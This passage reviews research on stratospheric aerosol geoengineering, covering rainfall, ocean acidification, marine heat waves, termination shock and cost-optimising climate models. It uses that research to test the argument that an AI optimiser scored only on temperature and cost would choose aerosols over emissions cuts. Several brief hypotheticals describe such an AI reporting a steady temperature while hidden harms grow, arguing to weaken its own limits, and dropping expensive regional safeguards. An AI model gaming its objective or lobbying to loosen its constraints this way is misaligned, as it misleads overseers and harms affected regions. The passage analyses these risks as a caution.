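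Global rainfall is itself an average, so restoring it would not restore the rain in every region. The North American monsoon lost 7% of its rain both with and without the dimming, so on this straight-line assumption no amount of dimming would help. The control algorithms discussed later vary the dimming by latitude and season, which gives a designer more than one quantity to adjust.

### Comparing G1 with unchecked warming

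All the losses so far are relative to the pre-industrial climate, which is no longer an option. People deciding whether to use aerosols would want to compare a world with dimming to one with the same amount of carbon dioxide but no dimming. On most measures, the dimmed world is closer to the pre-industrial climate. Its global rainfall is 4.5% below the pre-industrial level, compared with 6.9% above it without dimming. In the GeoMIP runs without dimming, months with very heavy rain became over 50% more frequent than in pre-industrial times, which would probably mean more floods. With dimming, they became up to 20% less frequent.

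Evaporation also falls, so less rain does not always mean drier ground. The difference between rainfall and evaporation is a better guide to how much water is left for rivers and soils. Kravitz and colleagues found that this difference changed by less than 0.2 millimetres a day over 92% of the globe, and that the dimming removed about two-thirds of the change that carbon dioxide would otherwise have caused. Tilmes and colleagues are more cautious about what this means for real soils and rivers, because climate models represent soil moisture and river runoff crudely.

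Kravitz and colleagues also report that the change in rainfall stayed within natural variability over 96% of the globe, deserts excluded. They counted a lasting change in average rainfall as natural if it was within 1.96 standard deviations of year-to-year rainfall. This is a lenient test, because a region whose typical year became as dry as a one-in-30 drought year used to be would pass it.

The comparison with unchecked warming also varies by region. In East Asia, the rainfall change with dimming was at least half as large as the change without it. In North America, South America and southern Africa, the two were similar in size.

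Dimming disturbs rainfall less when it offsets only part of the warming. Irvine, Emanuel and colleagues (2019), in *Halving warming with idealized solar geoengineering moderates key climate hazards*, used dimming to offset half of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Their main model was detailed enough to simulate tropical cyclones. For extreme rainfall and for water availability, the local change was larger with dimming than with carbon dioxide alone on less than 0.4% of the world's ice-free land. This fits the table above, where half the full dimming leaves global rainfall only about 1% too high.

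The study dimmed the Sun instead of simulating aerosols, which heat the stratosphere and can thereby shift winds and rain. Irvine and David Keith repeated the test in 2020 with simulations of stratospheric sulfate. The share of land with a larger change in water availability rose to 1.3%, and those places became wetter. The figures came from a single climate model, and Irvine and Keith scaled down the results of stronger cooling instead of simulating the half-strength case.

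A second objection is that both studies treat any move away from the earlier climate as bad and any move back as good. If carbon dioxide would have brought more rain to a dry region, and dimming takes that rain away again, the region counts as better off, even though farmers there might have preferred the extra rain. The small percentages therefore measure how well dimming preserves the earlier climate, which is not quite the same as how few people it harms.

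### What a 1.5 °C limit would do to rainfall

G1 removes all of the warming, but an AI told to keep warming below 1.5 °C would need to remove only part of it. If carbon dioxide alone would warm the planet by 3 °C, meeting the limit with aerosols would mean offsetting half of that, as in the 2019 study. The rainfall problem would then be much smaller at first.

The G1 averages give a rough idea of how it would grow. They imply that 1.5 °C of warming from carbon dioxide raises global rainfall by about 2.1%, and that cancelling each further degree of warming by dimming lowers it by about 0.9%. Rainfall would return to its pre-industrial level once dimming had cancelled 2.3 °C, and fall below it with more dimming. At today's rate of carbon dioxide emissions, which adds about 0.018 °C a year, that would take nearly 130 years.

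An AI that used aerosols to stay at its limit while emissions continued could therefore report a steady 1.5 °C for more than a century before global rainfall dropped below the pre-industrial average. But rainfall would be declining from the day the spraying began. *Impact of geoengineering on the global hydrological cycle* (Allen, Stier and Frame, 2008) argues from the atmosphere's energy budget that no such scheme could cool the planet substantially without significantly affecting the water cycle. Whether people welcomed that effect would depend on where they lived and how much warming the aerosols were offsetting.

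## Ocean acidification and ecosystems in a cooled world with high carbon dioxide

Ocean acidification is a clearer test of the argument's fourth premise than changes in rainfall are, because its main cause is carbon dioxide, which aerosols do not remove from the air. Whether a change in rainfall counts as harm depends on the region and the baseline used for comparison.

Much of the recent evidence comes from climate simulations called ARISE-SAI. Coupe's workshop slides, *Phytoplankton response under SAI differs due to upgrading MARBL configuration* (2025), describe the design. Emissions follow an intermediate pathway, SSP2-4.5. Sulfate injections begin in 2035, when simulated warming reaches 1.5 °C, and hold it at that level until about 2070. An algorithm controls where the aerosols are injected but has no control over emissions, so these runs, like G1, don't test whether an optimiser would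 choose aerosols over emissions cuts.

### How carbon dioxide acidifies seawater

The ocean has absorbed about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people have emitted since industrialisation began. It becomes more acidic in four steps:

1. Carbon dioxide dissolves in surface water until the amount in the water balances the amount in the air.
2. Some of it reacts with water to form carbonic acid, which splits into hydrogen ions and bicarbonate ions. Hydrogen ions are what make water acidic. The pH scale measures them in reverse, so a fall of one unit means ten times as many.
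3. Most of the new hydrogen ions combine with carbonate ions already in the water and turn them into more bicarbonate. The water therefore loses carbonate.
4. Corals, mussels and some plankton build their skeletons and shells from calcium carbonate. With less carbonate in the water, building takes more energy, and existing shells can weaken or dissolve.

Marine scientists track the last step with the aragonite saturation state, written Ω. Aragonite is the form of calcium carbonate in coral skeletons. Kelsey Roberts, Tyler Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Potential Impacts of Climate Interventions on Marine Ecosystems*, define it as:

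Ω = [Ca²⁺] × [CO₃²⁻] / Ksp

The brackets stand for the concentrations of calcium and carbonate ions, and Ksp is a constant for how easily the mineral dissolves. Aragonite tends to form when Ω is above 1 and to dissolve when it is below 1. Corals need Ω to be well above 1. Before the industrial revolution, it was above 3.3 around almost all shallow reefs.

Two further equations link these quantities to the carbon dioxide in the water:

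[H⁺] = K₁ × [CO₂] / [HCO₃⁻]

[CO₃²⁻] = K₂ × [HCO₃⁻] / [H⁺]

K₁ and K₂ are constants that change a little with temperature, and neither equation includes sunlight. Bicarbonate (HCO₃⁻) is by far the most plentiful of the three forms of carbon, so its concentration changes relatively little. If dissolved carbon dioxide doubles, hydrogen ions nearly double according to the first equation, and carbonate then nearly halves according to the second. For typical surface water, a fuller calculation gives about 80% more hydrogen ions and 40% less carbonate.

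Carbon dioxide in the air has been rising by about 2.6 parts per million a year. If an AI used aerosols to hold warming at 1.5 °C while that rise continued, its temperature score would not change. But in about 50 years, carbon dioxide would reach twice its pre-industrial level, and the surface ocean would have lost roughly 40% of its carbonate.

### Why cooling hardly changes the acidity

Temperature has some influence on acidification because it affects how much of the emitted carbon ends up in the air, in the sea and on land. *Sensitivity of ocean acidification to geoengineered climate stabilization* (Matthews, Cao and Caldeira, 2009) examined this effect with a single global model. In the simulations, a cooler climate let plants and soils store more carbon, which left less carbon dioxide in the air and slowed the fall in ocean pH somewhat.

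Cooling did not raise the aragonite saturation state (Ω) in the model. Cold water holds more dissolved carbon dioxide than warm water, which reduces its carbonate. For the same reason, polar water has a much lower Ω than tropical water, even though their pH is similar. The loss of carbonate from cooling cancelled the gain from the extra carbon stored on land. Matthews and his co-authors also found that without the extra storage, cooling had little effect on pH and made Ω fall faster.

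An earlier experiment by Cao, Caldeira and Jain (2007) gives a sense of the size of these effects. It didn't simulate aerosols, but it applied the same carbon dioxide emissions to a world that warmed and to one whose climate stayed constant, which is roughly what perfect cooling would achieve. The pre-industrial ocean in the model had a pH of 8.17 and an Ω of 3.34. By the year 2500, these had changed as follows:

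| Warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide | Fall in surface pH | Ω in 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant climate) | 0.47 | 1.39 |
| 2.5 °C | 0.48 | 1.50 |
| 4.5 °C | 0.51 | 1.62 |

Preventing all of the warming reduced the fall in pH by between 0.01 and 0.04 units, out of about half a unit. It also left the saturation state slightly lower than in a warmer ocean.

Simulations consistently show that solar geoengineering has only a small effect on ocean acidity. Jin, Cao and Zhang (2022), in *Effects of solar radiation modification on the ocean carbon cycle*, compared a very high emissions pathway with and without solar geoengineering. By 2100, the cooling had lowered the concentration of hydrogen ions at the surface by 6%, which raised pH by about 0.03. For comparison, Roberts and Rohr's review cites models in which average ocean pH falls by up to 0.5 by 2100 without intervention.

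Estimates of the extra carbon storage behind this small benefit vary widely, partly because the studies assumed different emissions and amounts of cooling. Cao and Jiang (2017), in *Simulated effect of carbon cycle feedback on climate response to solar geoengineering*, found that solar geoengineering removed 47 billion tonnes of carbon from the air by 2100, mostly through storage on land. Jin and Cao (2023), in *Comparison of the carbon cycle and climate response to artificial ocean alkalinization*, report that the land took up an extra 140 billion tonnes, which lowered atmospheric carbon dioxide by 63 parts per million. Tjiputra, Grini and Lee (2016), in *Impact of idealized future stratospheric aerosol injection*, found a drop of only about 15 parts per million, and in their model the ocean, rather than the land, absorbed nearly 10% more carbon. Long Cao is an author of the first two studies,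 so the three estimates are not fully independent.

The newest simulations are less encouraging for corals. Coupe used a version of the ARISE-SAI model that represents shell-building plankton. With aerosols, pH was almost the same as without them, but the aragonite saturation state fell further and the plankton grew thinner shells. His slides cover a single run and have not been peer reviewed. However, a map for 2060–2069 in the review by Roberts and colleagues also shows that aerosols lowered the saturation state almost everywhere at the ocean surface, leaving fewer reefs in water with a saturation state above 3.3.

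These results resemble the case in which Matthews and his co-authors left out the extra storage on land. Roberts and colleagues point out that global models have tended to neglect how climate interventions affect atmospheric carbon dioxide, which is a likely reason for the resemblance. It therefore remains uncertain how far cooling would lower the saturation state. It is much better established that cooling would leave the pH nearly unchanged, because this follows from basic chemistry and appears in all of these models.

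Ocean acidification is thus a harm that aerosols leave in place. They don't cause it, apart from a small extra loss of saturation in colder water, and the oceans would have almost the same acidity if the world did nothing about climate change. Acidification counts against an aerosol plan only when the alternative is to cut emissions. Ken Caldeira, a co-author of the 2009 study, made that comparison in a statement quoted in the Ecological Society of America's *Shading Earth won't stop ocean acidification* (2009). He argued that one good reason to prefer emissions cuts is that they would spare the oceans from acidification, which this kind of geoengineering cannot do.

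### Marine heat waves

Heat also damages marine life, and cooling reduces that damage. A marine heat wave is a period when part of the ocean is much warmer than usual for the place and season. *Cooling strategy not a panacea for marine heat waves*, a Michigan State University article by Robin Smith (2026), describes one off the west coast of the United States between 2014 and 2016 that starved sea lions and seabirds. Another, off southern Chile in 2016, fed a toxic algal bloom that killed 100,000 tonnes of farmed salmon and trout.

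*Climate intervention through stratospheric aerosol injection may partially mitigate marine heatwaves* (Kounta, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared three simulated futures. The first followed the SSP2-4.5 scenario without aerosols. The second used aerosols to hold warming at about 1.5 °C, and the third used more aerosols to lower it to about 1.0 °C. For each future, the study compared marine heatwaves in 2050–2069 with those in 2015–2034.

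Without aerosols, heat waves became hotter and longer across 97% of the ocean, according to Smith. With the 1.5 °C target, they became less intense in 25% of the ocean and shorter in 21%. With the 1.0 °C target, those shares rose to 76% and 80%. The largest improvements were along the coasts of the tropical Atlantic, South Atlantic, Indian and Arctic oceans. Even with the stronger cooling, heat waves became longer and more intense in the North Atlantic, the tropical Pacific and parts of the Southern Ocean.

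The 25% figure makes the 1.5 °C programme look weaker than it is. The programme's aerosols hold the planet at its 2035 temperature, which is warmer than the average of the preceding 20 years. Most of the ocean would therefore be warmer than in the comparison period even if the programme worked perfectly. Compared with the same years without aerosols, both programmes reduced the average intensity and duration of heat waves.

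The regional differences are harder to dismiss. Kounta and her co-authors conclude that people in some places could see the aerosols as ineffective "even while the global mean temperature target is being met". Coupe's slides suggest this may be partly because an El Niño-like warming pattern persists in the Pacific under SAI. But both results come from versions of the same climate model, and the unprotected regions might be different in another model.

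### Reefs, plankton and fisheries

Coral reefs suffer from both heat and acidification, so cooling solves only part of their problem. *Could solar aerosol injection help save corals from bleaching* (2025), in the science magazine Eos, reported on simulations led by the oceanographer Gouri Anil. Without intervention, nearly all of the shallow equatorial reefs in her study would experience fatal heat stress by 2060. If aerosol injection began in 2035, only 10% of the reef area would be at risk of bleaching each year.

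Anil's simulations covered heat but not acidification. Kwiatkowski and co-authors (2015), whose research Roberts and colleagues describe, considered both and compared SAI with moderate emissions and with strong emissions cuts. The more strongly they assumed that a lower aragonite saturation state makes corals easier to bleach, the smaller SAI's advantage was. It is still unclear how strongly heat and acidification interact. Reefs may struggle under any plan, since other work in the review projects that they will stop growing at a sustainable rate after 2050 even with low emissions.

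Cooling has similarly mixed effects along the coasts of Africa. Awo, Abiodun and colleagues (2026), in *Projected future of African marine ecosystems under climate change*, used the same 1.5 °C simulations. Without aerosols, the sea surface along the coast warmed by 1.5 °C by 2069, and chlorophyll, a measure of how much plankton is in the water, fell by between 10% and 62%. Oxygen in the Gulf of Guinea dropped by 10–30% at depths of 100 to 200 metres. The aerosols kept surface temperature and chlorophyll steady and slowed the loss of oxygen near the surface. They did little to slow the loss at greater depths, and the water continued to acidify.

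Some ecosystems would lose a benefit of warming. In Coupe's run, sea ice recovered under SAI and plankton grew less in polar waters than they would have in a warmer world. Over the whole ocean, the effect on plankton growth appears modest. Jin and colleagues found little difference between simulations with and without reflected sunlight. Lauvset and co-authors (2017), also cited in the review, found that SAI limited the decline in growth, but less than emissions cuts did, partly because it reduced the sunlight reaching the water.

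Roberts and colleagues cite a group of models in which the total mass of fish and other marine animals falls by about 19% by 2100 under high emissions and by 7% under strong emissions cuts. When their review appeared, no study had estimated the change in a world cooled by aerosols.

### Side effects of the aerosols on light, ozone and rain

There is also little research on land ecosystems. Phoebe Zarnetske, an ecologist who worked on the heat wave study, led a 2021 paper on the ecological effects of reflecting sunlight. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a review of the worst things that SAI might cause, Tang and Kemp (2021) report that her team expects some communities of species to benefit and others to suffer. Plant communities could change in structure and range, especially if the cooling were strong and began quickly. In 2026, Zarnetske told Smith that "very little" was still known about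 the ecological impacts.

Plants' response is hard to predict partly because aerosols change the kind of light they receive as well as the amount. The particles block a little sunlight and scatter more of it, so a larger share arrives from all parts of the sky. This diffuse light reaches the shaded lower leaves of a forest, which can increase photosynthesis even though the total light has fallen. Scientists measured this increase on clear days in a Massachusetts forest after the Pinatubo eruption. Crops may gain less. Proctor and colleagues (2018) used harvests after past eruptions to estimate the effect of SAI on yields, and concluded that the harm from lost sunlight would roughly cancel the benefit from cooling.

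Aerosols could also affect the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Sulfate droplets provide surfaces for the chemical reactions that let chlorine destroy ozone. In *Stratospheric solar geoengineering without ozone loss*, Keith, Weisenstein and colleagues (2016) say that injecting sulfuric acid would damage the layer, and they propose using calcite, the mineral in limestone, which might even repair it. Roberts and colleagues expect a milder effect, a delay in the recovery of ozone over the poles. Tang and Kemp add that some studies now find little harm, or even an increase in ozone, from commonly proposed materials. The size of this side effect therefore depends on the material and the dose, and an AI scored only on temperature and cost would have no reason to choose a safer material if it was more expensive.

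The sulfur from SAI eventually falls back to the surface. The climatologist Alan Robock told Eos that it would produce "acid rain, acid snow", but its direct contribution to ocean acidification would be tiny. Suppose a programme used 10 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, about as much as a Pinatubo eruption every two years, and all of it fell into the sea as sulfuric acid. The acid would use up about 0.3 trillion moles of carbonate ions a year. The ocean takes up roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, enough to use up about 230 trillion moles, more than 700 times as much.

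Roberts and colleagues also conclude that sulfate does not drive global ocean acidification, though they say its local effects on seawater deserve study. Tang and Kemp describe the projected damage to land ecosystems as relatively minor, but warn that it could become serious at much larger doses. They judge that none of the direct side effects currently seems capable of causing a global catastrophe. They worry most about what would happen if the spraying stopped.

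### Termination shock

Aerosols offset warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it, so if a large programme stopped and nobody restarted it, the planet would warm towards the temperature set by those gases. In Jin and Cao's 2023 simulations, the temperature changed much faster after a sudden stop than on a very high emissions pathway with no geoengineering.

We can estimate how fast the planet would warm after spraying stops with the energy-balance equation used earlier to compare aerosols with emissions cuts. The table gives the warming for two sizes of programme, assuming that the aerosol forcing falls by about 63% each year after spraying stops. It excludes any warming from new emissions.

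| Time since the last injection | Programme of −1 watt per square metre | Programme of −2 watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 1 year | 0.04 °C | 0.09 °C |
| 5 years | 0.37 °C | 0.74 °C |
| 10 years | 0.61 °C | 1.23 °C |

Over the following ten years, stopping the smaller programme would more than double today's warming rate of 0.27 °C per decade, and stopping the larger one would more than quadruple it.

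Such a change would be especially hard on wildlife. Trisos and colleagues (2018) assessed the danger by how fast species would have to move to stay in the same climate. The speed is the rate of warming divided by how quickly temperature changes with distance:

speed (km per year) = warming (°C per year) / temperature gradient (°C per km)

In the middle latitudes, the average temperature falls by roughly 0.7 °C for every 100 km towards the pole. At today's rate of warming, a species there would have to move about 4 km a year to stay at the same temperature. In the decade after geoengineering suddenly stopped, the rebound in temperature alone would require about 9 km a year for the smaller programme and 18 km a year for the larger one. Many birds could move that fast, but trees, which spread only by seed, could not. The required speeds would be higher in the lowland tropics, where cooler air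 is far away, and lower on mountains, where a short climb is enough.

Parker and Irvine (2018) argue that a sudden stop is avoidable because there would be several months between the last injection and any serious warming, during which the original operator or someone else could resume spraying. The table supports this, since even for the larger programme a gap of a full year adds less than 0.1 °C. A strike, a change of government or the loss of some aircraft therefore need not cause a shock, and another country with suitable aircraft could take over.

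The remaining disagreement is about disasters that could keep everyone from spraying for years. In a 2024 version of their review, Tang and Kemp consider nuclear war, a pandemic and a solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859. They expect such a storm to cause widespread electrical failures for at least months and potentially years. The rebound in temperature would then affect societies already struggling to recover from the disaster. Nobody has good estimates of how likely this is, but an operator could limit the damage by keeping the programme small. Tang and Kemp consider the risks of a small, well-coordinated programme negligible.

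An AI that used aerosols to stay at 1.5 °C while emissions continued at today's rate would have to keep expanding its programme. The aerosols would offset about 0.2 °C of warming after ten years and 1.8 °C after a hundred. Global mean temperature would be 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level in both years, so the AI's score would not reflect the ninefold or greater increase in the warming that could return if the aerosols stopped.

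## An economic model told to stay below 2 °C at the lowest cost

The climate simulations described so far took emissions as given, so they could not show whether an optimiser would choose aerosols over emissions cuts. Some economic models optimise both. In *How can solar geoengineering and mitigation be combined under climate targets?* (2021), Khabbazan, Stankoweit and colleagues used one to find how to keep warming below 2 °C at the lowest cost, a goal much like one an AI might be given.

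The optimiser was a conventional numerical solver, not a learning system, but it met the first three premises of the argument about aerosols: its score depended only on temperature and cost, it could use aerosols, and aerosols were the cheaper option. The researchers assumed that aerosols were cheap, so the model is not evidence that they are, but it does show how much an optimiser uses them under that assumption.

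### The model and its options

The model, called MIND, treats the world as a single economy with a fossil fuel sector and a renewable energy sector. The solver searches for the path that keeps warming at or below 2 °C with the smallest loss of consumption. It can cut emissions, use aerosols or combine the two, but it cannot remove carbon dioxide from the air.

The model represents aerosols as a dimming of the Sun, as experiment G1 did. They cost 0.02% of the world's 2010 economic output for each watt per square metre, the upper end of the published range. Offsetting 3 watts per square metre would therefore cost 0.06% of that output. Meeting the limit with emissions cuts alone costs a little over 1% of consumption. Khabbazan and colleagues say MIND tends to underestimate the cost of emissions cuts by a factor of two compared with more detailed models.

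The score does not include damage from warming, so 1.9 °C of warming counts the same as 1 °C, and temperature makes a difference only if it exceeds the limit.

### The choice with only a temperature limit

When 2 °C was the only limit, aerosols almost completely replaced emissions cuts. Warming from carbon dioxide followed nearly the same course as in a run with no climate policy, and aerosols cancelled the part above 2 °C. The solver did not use them until the planet reached the limit, because starting earlier would have cost money without any benefit.

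The argument about aerosols predicts this outcome, and the optimiser reached it even though other options were available. In about half of the model's 26 land regions, rainfall moved outside the range that 2 °C of ordinary warming would have produced. Ocean acidification would also have continued, although the model does not measure it.

### Adding limits on regional rainfall

Khabbazan and colleagues then added guardrails, which are limits on other quantities that a plan must respect while it meets its main target. They reasoned that anyone who accepts 2 °C of warming has also accepted the changes in rainfall that come with it. Each region's rainfall therefore had to stay between its pre-industrial level and the level it would reach in a world 2 °C warmer without aerosols, plus a small margin at each end:

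−EA ≤ ΔP ≤ ΔP(2 °C) + EA, where carbon dioxide makes the region wetter

ΔP(2 °C) − EA ≤ ΔP ≤ EA, where carbon dioxide makes the region drier

ΔP is the change in the region's annual rainfall, ΔP(2 °C) is the change at 2 °C without aerosols, and EA is the extra margin, a fraction of the standard deviation of the region's rainfall from year to year. In East Asia, for example, this standard deviation is 5.65% of annual rainfall, and carbon dioxide adds 1.81% to rainfall for each degree of warming. With a margin of 10% of the standard deviation, East Asian rainfall may change by between −0.6% and +4.2%.

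The guardrails removed most of the aerosols:

| Options and limits | Aerosol cooling | Loss of consumption | Saving compared with emissions cuts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions cuts alone | none | a little over 1% | – |
| Both options, 5% margin | under 0.4 °C | about 0.7% | two-fifths |
| Both options, 10% margin | under 0.8 °C | about 0.45% | three-fifths |
| Both options, no guardrails | whatever exceeds 2 °C | close to zero | nearly all |

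The loss is the permanent percentage cut in consumption that would leave people as badly off as the policy does. The savings figures come from the paper's main text; its abstract gives somewhat higher figures, from about half to nearly two-thirds. Khabbazan and colleagues report that even with the 10% margin, the guardrails cut aerosol use to a third of what it would otherwise have been.

The loss from the guardrails depends heavily on the size of the margin. Widening it from 10% to 15% of the standard deviation lowered the loss by another 0.15 percentage points, and at 50% the loss was only about 0.01%. Because the margin applies to average rainfall rather than to a single bad year, half a standard deviation is a larger change than it may sound.

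### A worked example with two options

The guardrails took away two-thirds of the aerosols but left three-fifths of the savings. A small example shows why a limited amount of aerosol is worth so much to an optimiser. Suppose a planner needs one unit of cooling and can get an amount m from emissions cuts and an amount s from aerosols. The numbers are illustrative:

minimise 100m² + 5s, where m + s = 1

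The cost of emissions cuts rises with the square of m because the first cuts are cheap and the last ones are very expensive. Every unit of aerosol costs the same. Replacing s with 1 − m turns the cost into 100m² − 5m + 5, which is lowest when 200m = 5. The planner therefore chooses m = 0.025 and s = 0.975, at a cost of about 4.9. A cap on s changes the answer as follows:

| Cap on aerosols | Emissions cuts (m) | Aerosols (s) | Total cost |
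|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.025 | 0.975 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 81.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

With the cap at 0.3, emissions cuts provide 70% of the cooling instead of 2.5%, and the cost rises about tenfold. The plan still costs half as much as one without aerosols, because the aerosols replace the most expensive cuts.

The cap also creates a strong incentive to loosen it. At 0.3, an extra 0.01 of aerosol costs 0.05 and avoids about 1.4 of emissions cuts. An AI that could influence its own limits, for instance by advising on them, would have a reason to argue for weaker ones.

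### The two regions that set the limit

In MIND, rainfall in just two of the 26 regions decides how much aerosol the solver can use. The first is Amazonia, where rainfall falls by 1.35% for each degree of warming from carbon dioxide but recovers by only 0.18% for each degree of cooling from a dimmed Sun. The second is south equatorial Africa, where carbon dioxide hardly changes rainfall but each degree of dimming removes 0.91% of it. If C is the warming from carbon dioxide and S the cooling from aerosols, both in degrees, the guardrails with a 10% margin are:

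Amazonia: −1.35C + 0.18S ≥ −3.14

South equatorial Africa: 0.04C − 0.91S ≥ −0.57

These two lines are enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour:

1. Carbon dioxide warms the planet to 2 °C, and the solver uses no aerosols.
2. Emissions continue, and aerosols cancel the additional warming. Amazonia keeps getting drier because the aerosols restore so little of its rain. It reaches its guardrail once they have cancelled 0.38 °C.
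3. From then on, every further 0.01 °C of warming from carbon dioxide takes 0.075 °C of aerosol cooling to keep Amazonia from drying out further. The planet as a whole therefore cools below 2 °C.
4. South equatorial Africa reaches its own guardrail when the aerosol cooling totals 0.74 °C. Any more carbon dioxide would now push one of the two regions over its limit, so emissions have to stop.

With the 5% margin, the same calculation gives 0.41 °C of aerosol cooling. Both results are close to the full model's figures of 0.8 °C and 0.4 °C. The final temperature is about 1.7 °C in this simplified version and about 1.5 °C in the full model with the 10% margin.

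In the third step, the solver uses aerosols to cool the planet more than it was told to, because that is the cheapest way to gain a little more room for emissions in a region that aerosols barely help. Guardrails reduced the total amount of aerosol but gave the solver no incentive to avoid using it.

Khabbazan and colleagues also let the solver drop the guardrails one region at a time, starting with whichever saved the most money. It dropped Amazonia's first, followed by those of south equatorial Africa, Central America and West Africa. An AI allowed to trade regions off against each other would make the same choice because those regions' limits were expensive to respect, even if its designers cared equally about people in every region.

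The list of limiting regions is uncertain because the rainfall figures are averages from nine climate models that disagree widely. For Amazonia, the spread between the models (2.39 percentage points) is larger than the average effect of carbon dioxide (1.35), so some models could have the region getting wetter. To test the effect of this disagreement, the researchers redrew all the rainfall figures at random 1,000 times. The median loss rose from 0.45% to about 0.85% with the 10% margin, and from almost nothing to about 0.4% with the 50% margin. The list may therefore name the wrong regions, but including the uncertainty strengthens the more general finding that regional limits leave little room for aerosols.

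The guardrails limit only changes in annual rainfall, so a region could meet its limit if a wet winter made up for a failed monsoon. They don't directly address ocean acidification. Khabbazan and colleagues call them necessary but not sufficient conditions for using aerosols, and expect that limits on other side effects would further reduce the amount used.

### When the limit cannot be met without aerosols

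All of these results assume a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, meaning that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by that much. The true value could be higher, so Khabbazan and colleagues repeated the runs with values from 1.5 °C to 5 °C. Costs rose quickly with sensitivity, and above a certain point the solver could not find any plan that stayed below 2 °C:

| Options and limits | Sensitivity at which 2 °C becomes unreachable |
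|---|---|
| Emissions cuts alone | 3.75 °C |
| Both options, 5% margin | 4.25 °C |
| Both options, 10% margin | 5 °C |

(The abstract puts the threshold for emissions cuts alone at about 4 °C.)

If sensitivity were 4 °C, an AI with an absolute temperature limit could not meet it through emissions cuts alone. Aerosols, otherwise a cheap substitute for those cuts, would be the only way to obey the instruction, and even a careful AI would have to use them or report that the limit was out of reach.

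Delay has the same effect as a higher sensitivity, because it uses up the emissions that the limit allows. The world has emitted roughly another 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since the paper appeared, enough for about 0.09 °C of warming. But Khabbazan and colleagues expect that a model that could also remove carbon dioxide from the air would use fewer aerosols to stay below 2 °C.

### Putting a price on the damage

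A designer could charge for the harm aerosols do instead of capping them. In the worked example, adding a charge of 135 per unit of aerosol to its direct cost of 5 leads to the same mix as the cap of 0.3. But the right charge is hard to know. At half that charge, the planner would use 0.64 units of aerosol, more than twice as much. With a charge of 195 or more, it would use none.

Many economists give the model no temperature target and have it minimise the combined cost of climate damage and climate policy. Belaia, Moreno-Cruz and Keith (2021), in *Optimal Climate Policy in 3D*, did this with DICE, a widely used model of the world economy and climate, and let it choose among emissions cuts, carbon dioxide removal and solar geoengineering. They warn that if aerosols were added to such a model without accounting for their imperfections, they would dominate any optimal policy, much as they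 did in MIND.

Their main correction is a formula for how much climate damage is left after aerosols have done their work:

E = 1 + g² − 2g cos θ

E is the remaining share of the damage, and g is the aerosol forcing as a fraction of the greenhouse gas forcing. The angle θ measures the mismatch between the two patterns of climate change. If the effects of aerosols were the exact opposite of carbon dioxide's, θ would be zero, and a full dose (g = 1) would remove all of the damage. At 30°, a full dose leaves 27% of the damage, even though the global temperature is back to normal. The best dose is then 87% of a full one, which leaves 25%. At 10°, only 3% remains.

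Estimates of the angle depend on which part of the climate is measured. Simulations by Peter Irvine and David Keith give about 6° for average temperature and 25° to 30° for the balance of rainfall and evaporation. Belaia and colleagues chose 30° to be cautious. They also added a charge of 0.1% of world output for each watt per square metre, to cover direct costs and side effects such as deaths from air pollution as the particles sink to the ground.

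Changing these assumptions changed the policy considerably:

| Assumption about aerosols | Peak aerosol forcing (W/m²) | Peak warming | Year of net-zero emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | – | 3.6 °C | 2100 |
| 30° mismatch | 4.0 | 1.5 °C | 2126 |
| 30° mismatch, side effects doubled | 3.3 | 1.8 °C | 2116 |
| 10° mismatch | 7.5 | 1.0 °C | 2199 |
| No mismatch, but side effects grow with the square of the dose | 1.8 | 2.8 °C | 2117 |

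The peak amount of aerosol varies by a factor of four between reasonable-sounding assumptions, and the date of net-zero emissions moves by more than 80 years. Every version that includes aerosols also delays emissions cuts. With the 30° mismatch, the model makes 26% fewer cuts between 2020 and 2050 than it would with emissions cuts alone. Belaia and colleagues treat this delay as a benefit because it raises the model's measure of welfare. *An Economic Anatomy of Optimal Climate Policy* (Moreno-Cruz, Wagner and Keith, 2018), an earlier theoretical paper, similarly found higher emissions but lower temperatures once geoengineering was available.

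However, aerosols never replaced emissions cuts as thoroughly as they did in MIND without guardrails. The damage left by the mismatch and the cost of side effects both grow with the amount of greenhouse gas, so the model cuts emissions and later removes carbon dioxide. Belaia and colleagues note that aerosols do not address ocean acidification, but their formula has no term for it, so even this more careful score omits a harm that the previous section showed to be almost certain.

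They also ran the model with a 2 °C target and a cap on aerosols. Allowing up to 1 watt per square metre cut the total cost of the policy by 43% but reduced emissions cuts and carbon removal by only 14%. This matches the worked example, where a small allowance of aerosol replaces the most expensive measures and leaves most of the others in place.

### The price of an interruption

Belaia and colleagues assume that a single well-meaning decision-maker runs the programme for as long as it is needed. They include the cost of backup equipment to prevent an interruption, but not the chance that one happens anyway. Goes, Tuana and Keller included that chance in *The economics (or lack thereof) of aerosol geoengineering* (2011) and came to a much less favourable conclusion. In the short summary passed on by ThinkProgress' *Science Sunday*, aerosols are too risky and not cost-effective.

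Goes, Tuana and Keller used a model in which climate damage depends on how fast the planet warms as well as on how warm it gets. They found that substituting aerosols for emissions cuts can be a poor investment, because a termination shock can cost more than all the cuts that the aerosols replaced. Even without an interruption, aerosols replaced few emissions cuts unless the damage they caused was fairly low.

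The likelihood of a failure matters as much as its cost. A 1% chance of a permanent stop each year would mean a 63% chance over a century, and a 0.1% chance each year would mean about 10%. Nobody has good estimates of this probability (see the discussion of termination shock), so a modeller has to assume one.

In the worked example, suppose the expected cost of an interruption is 100s², which grows with the size of the programme because a larger one would cause a faster rebound. The planner then chooses 0.49 units of aerosol instead of 0.975. If the expected cost is four times as high, it chooses 0.2.

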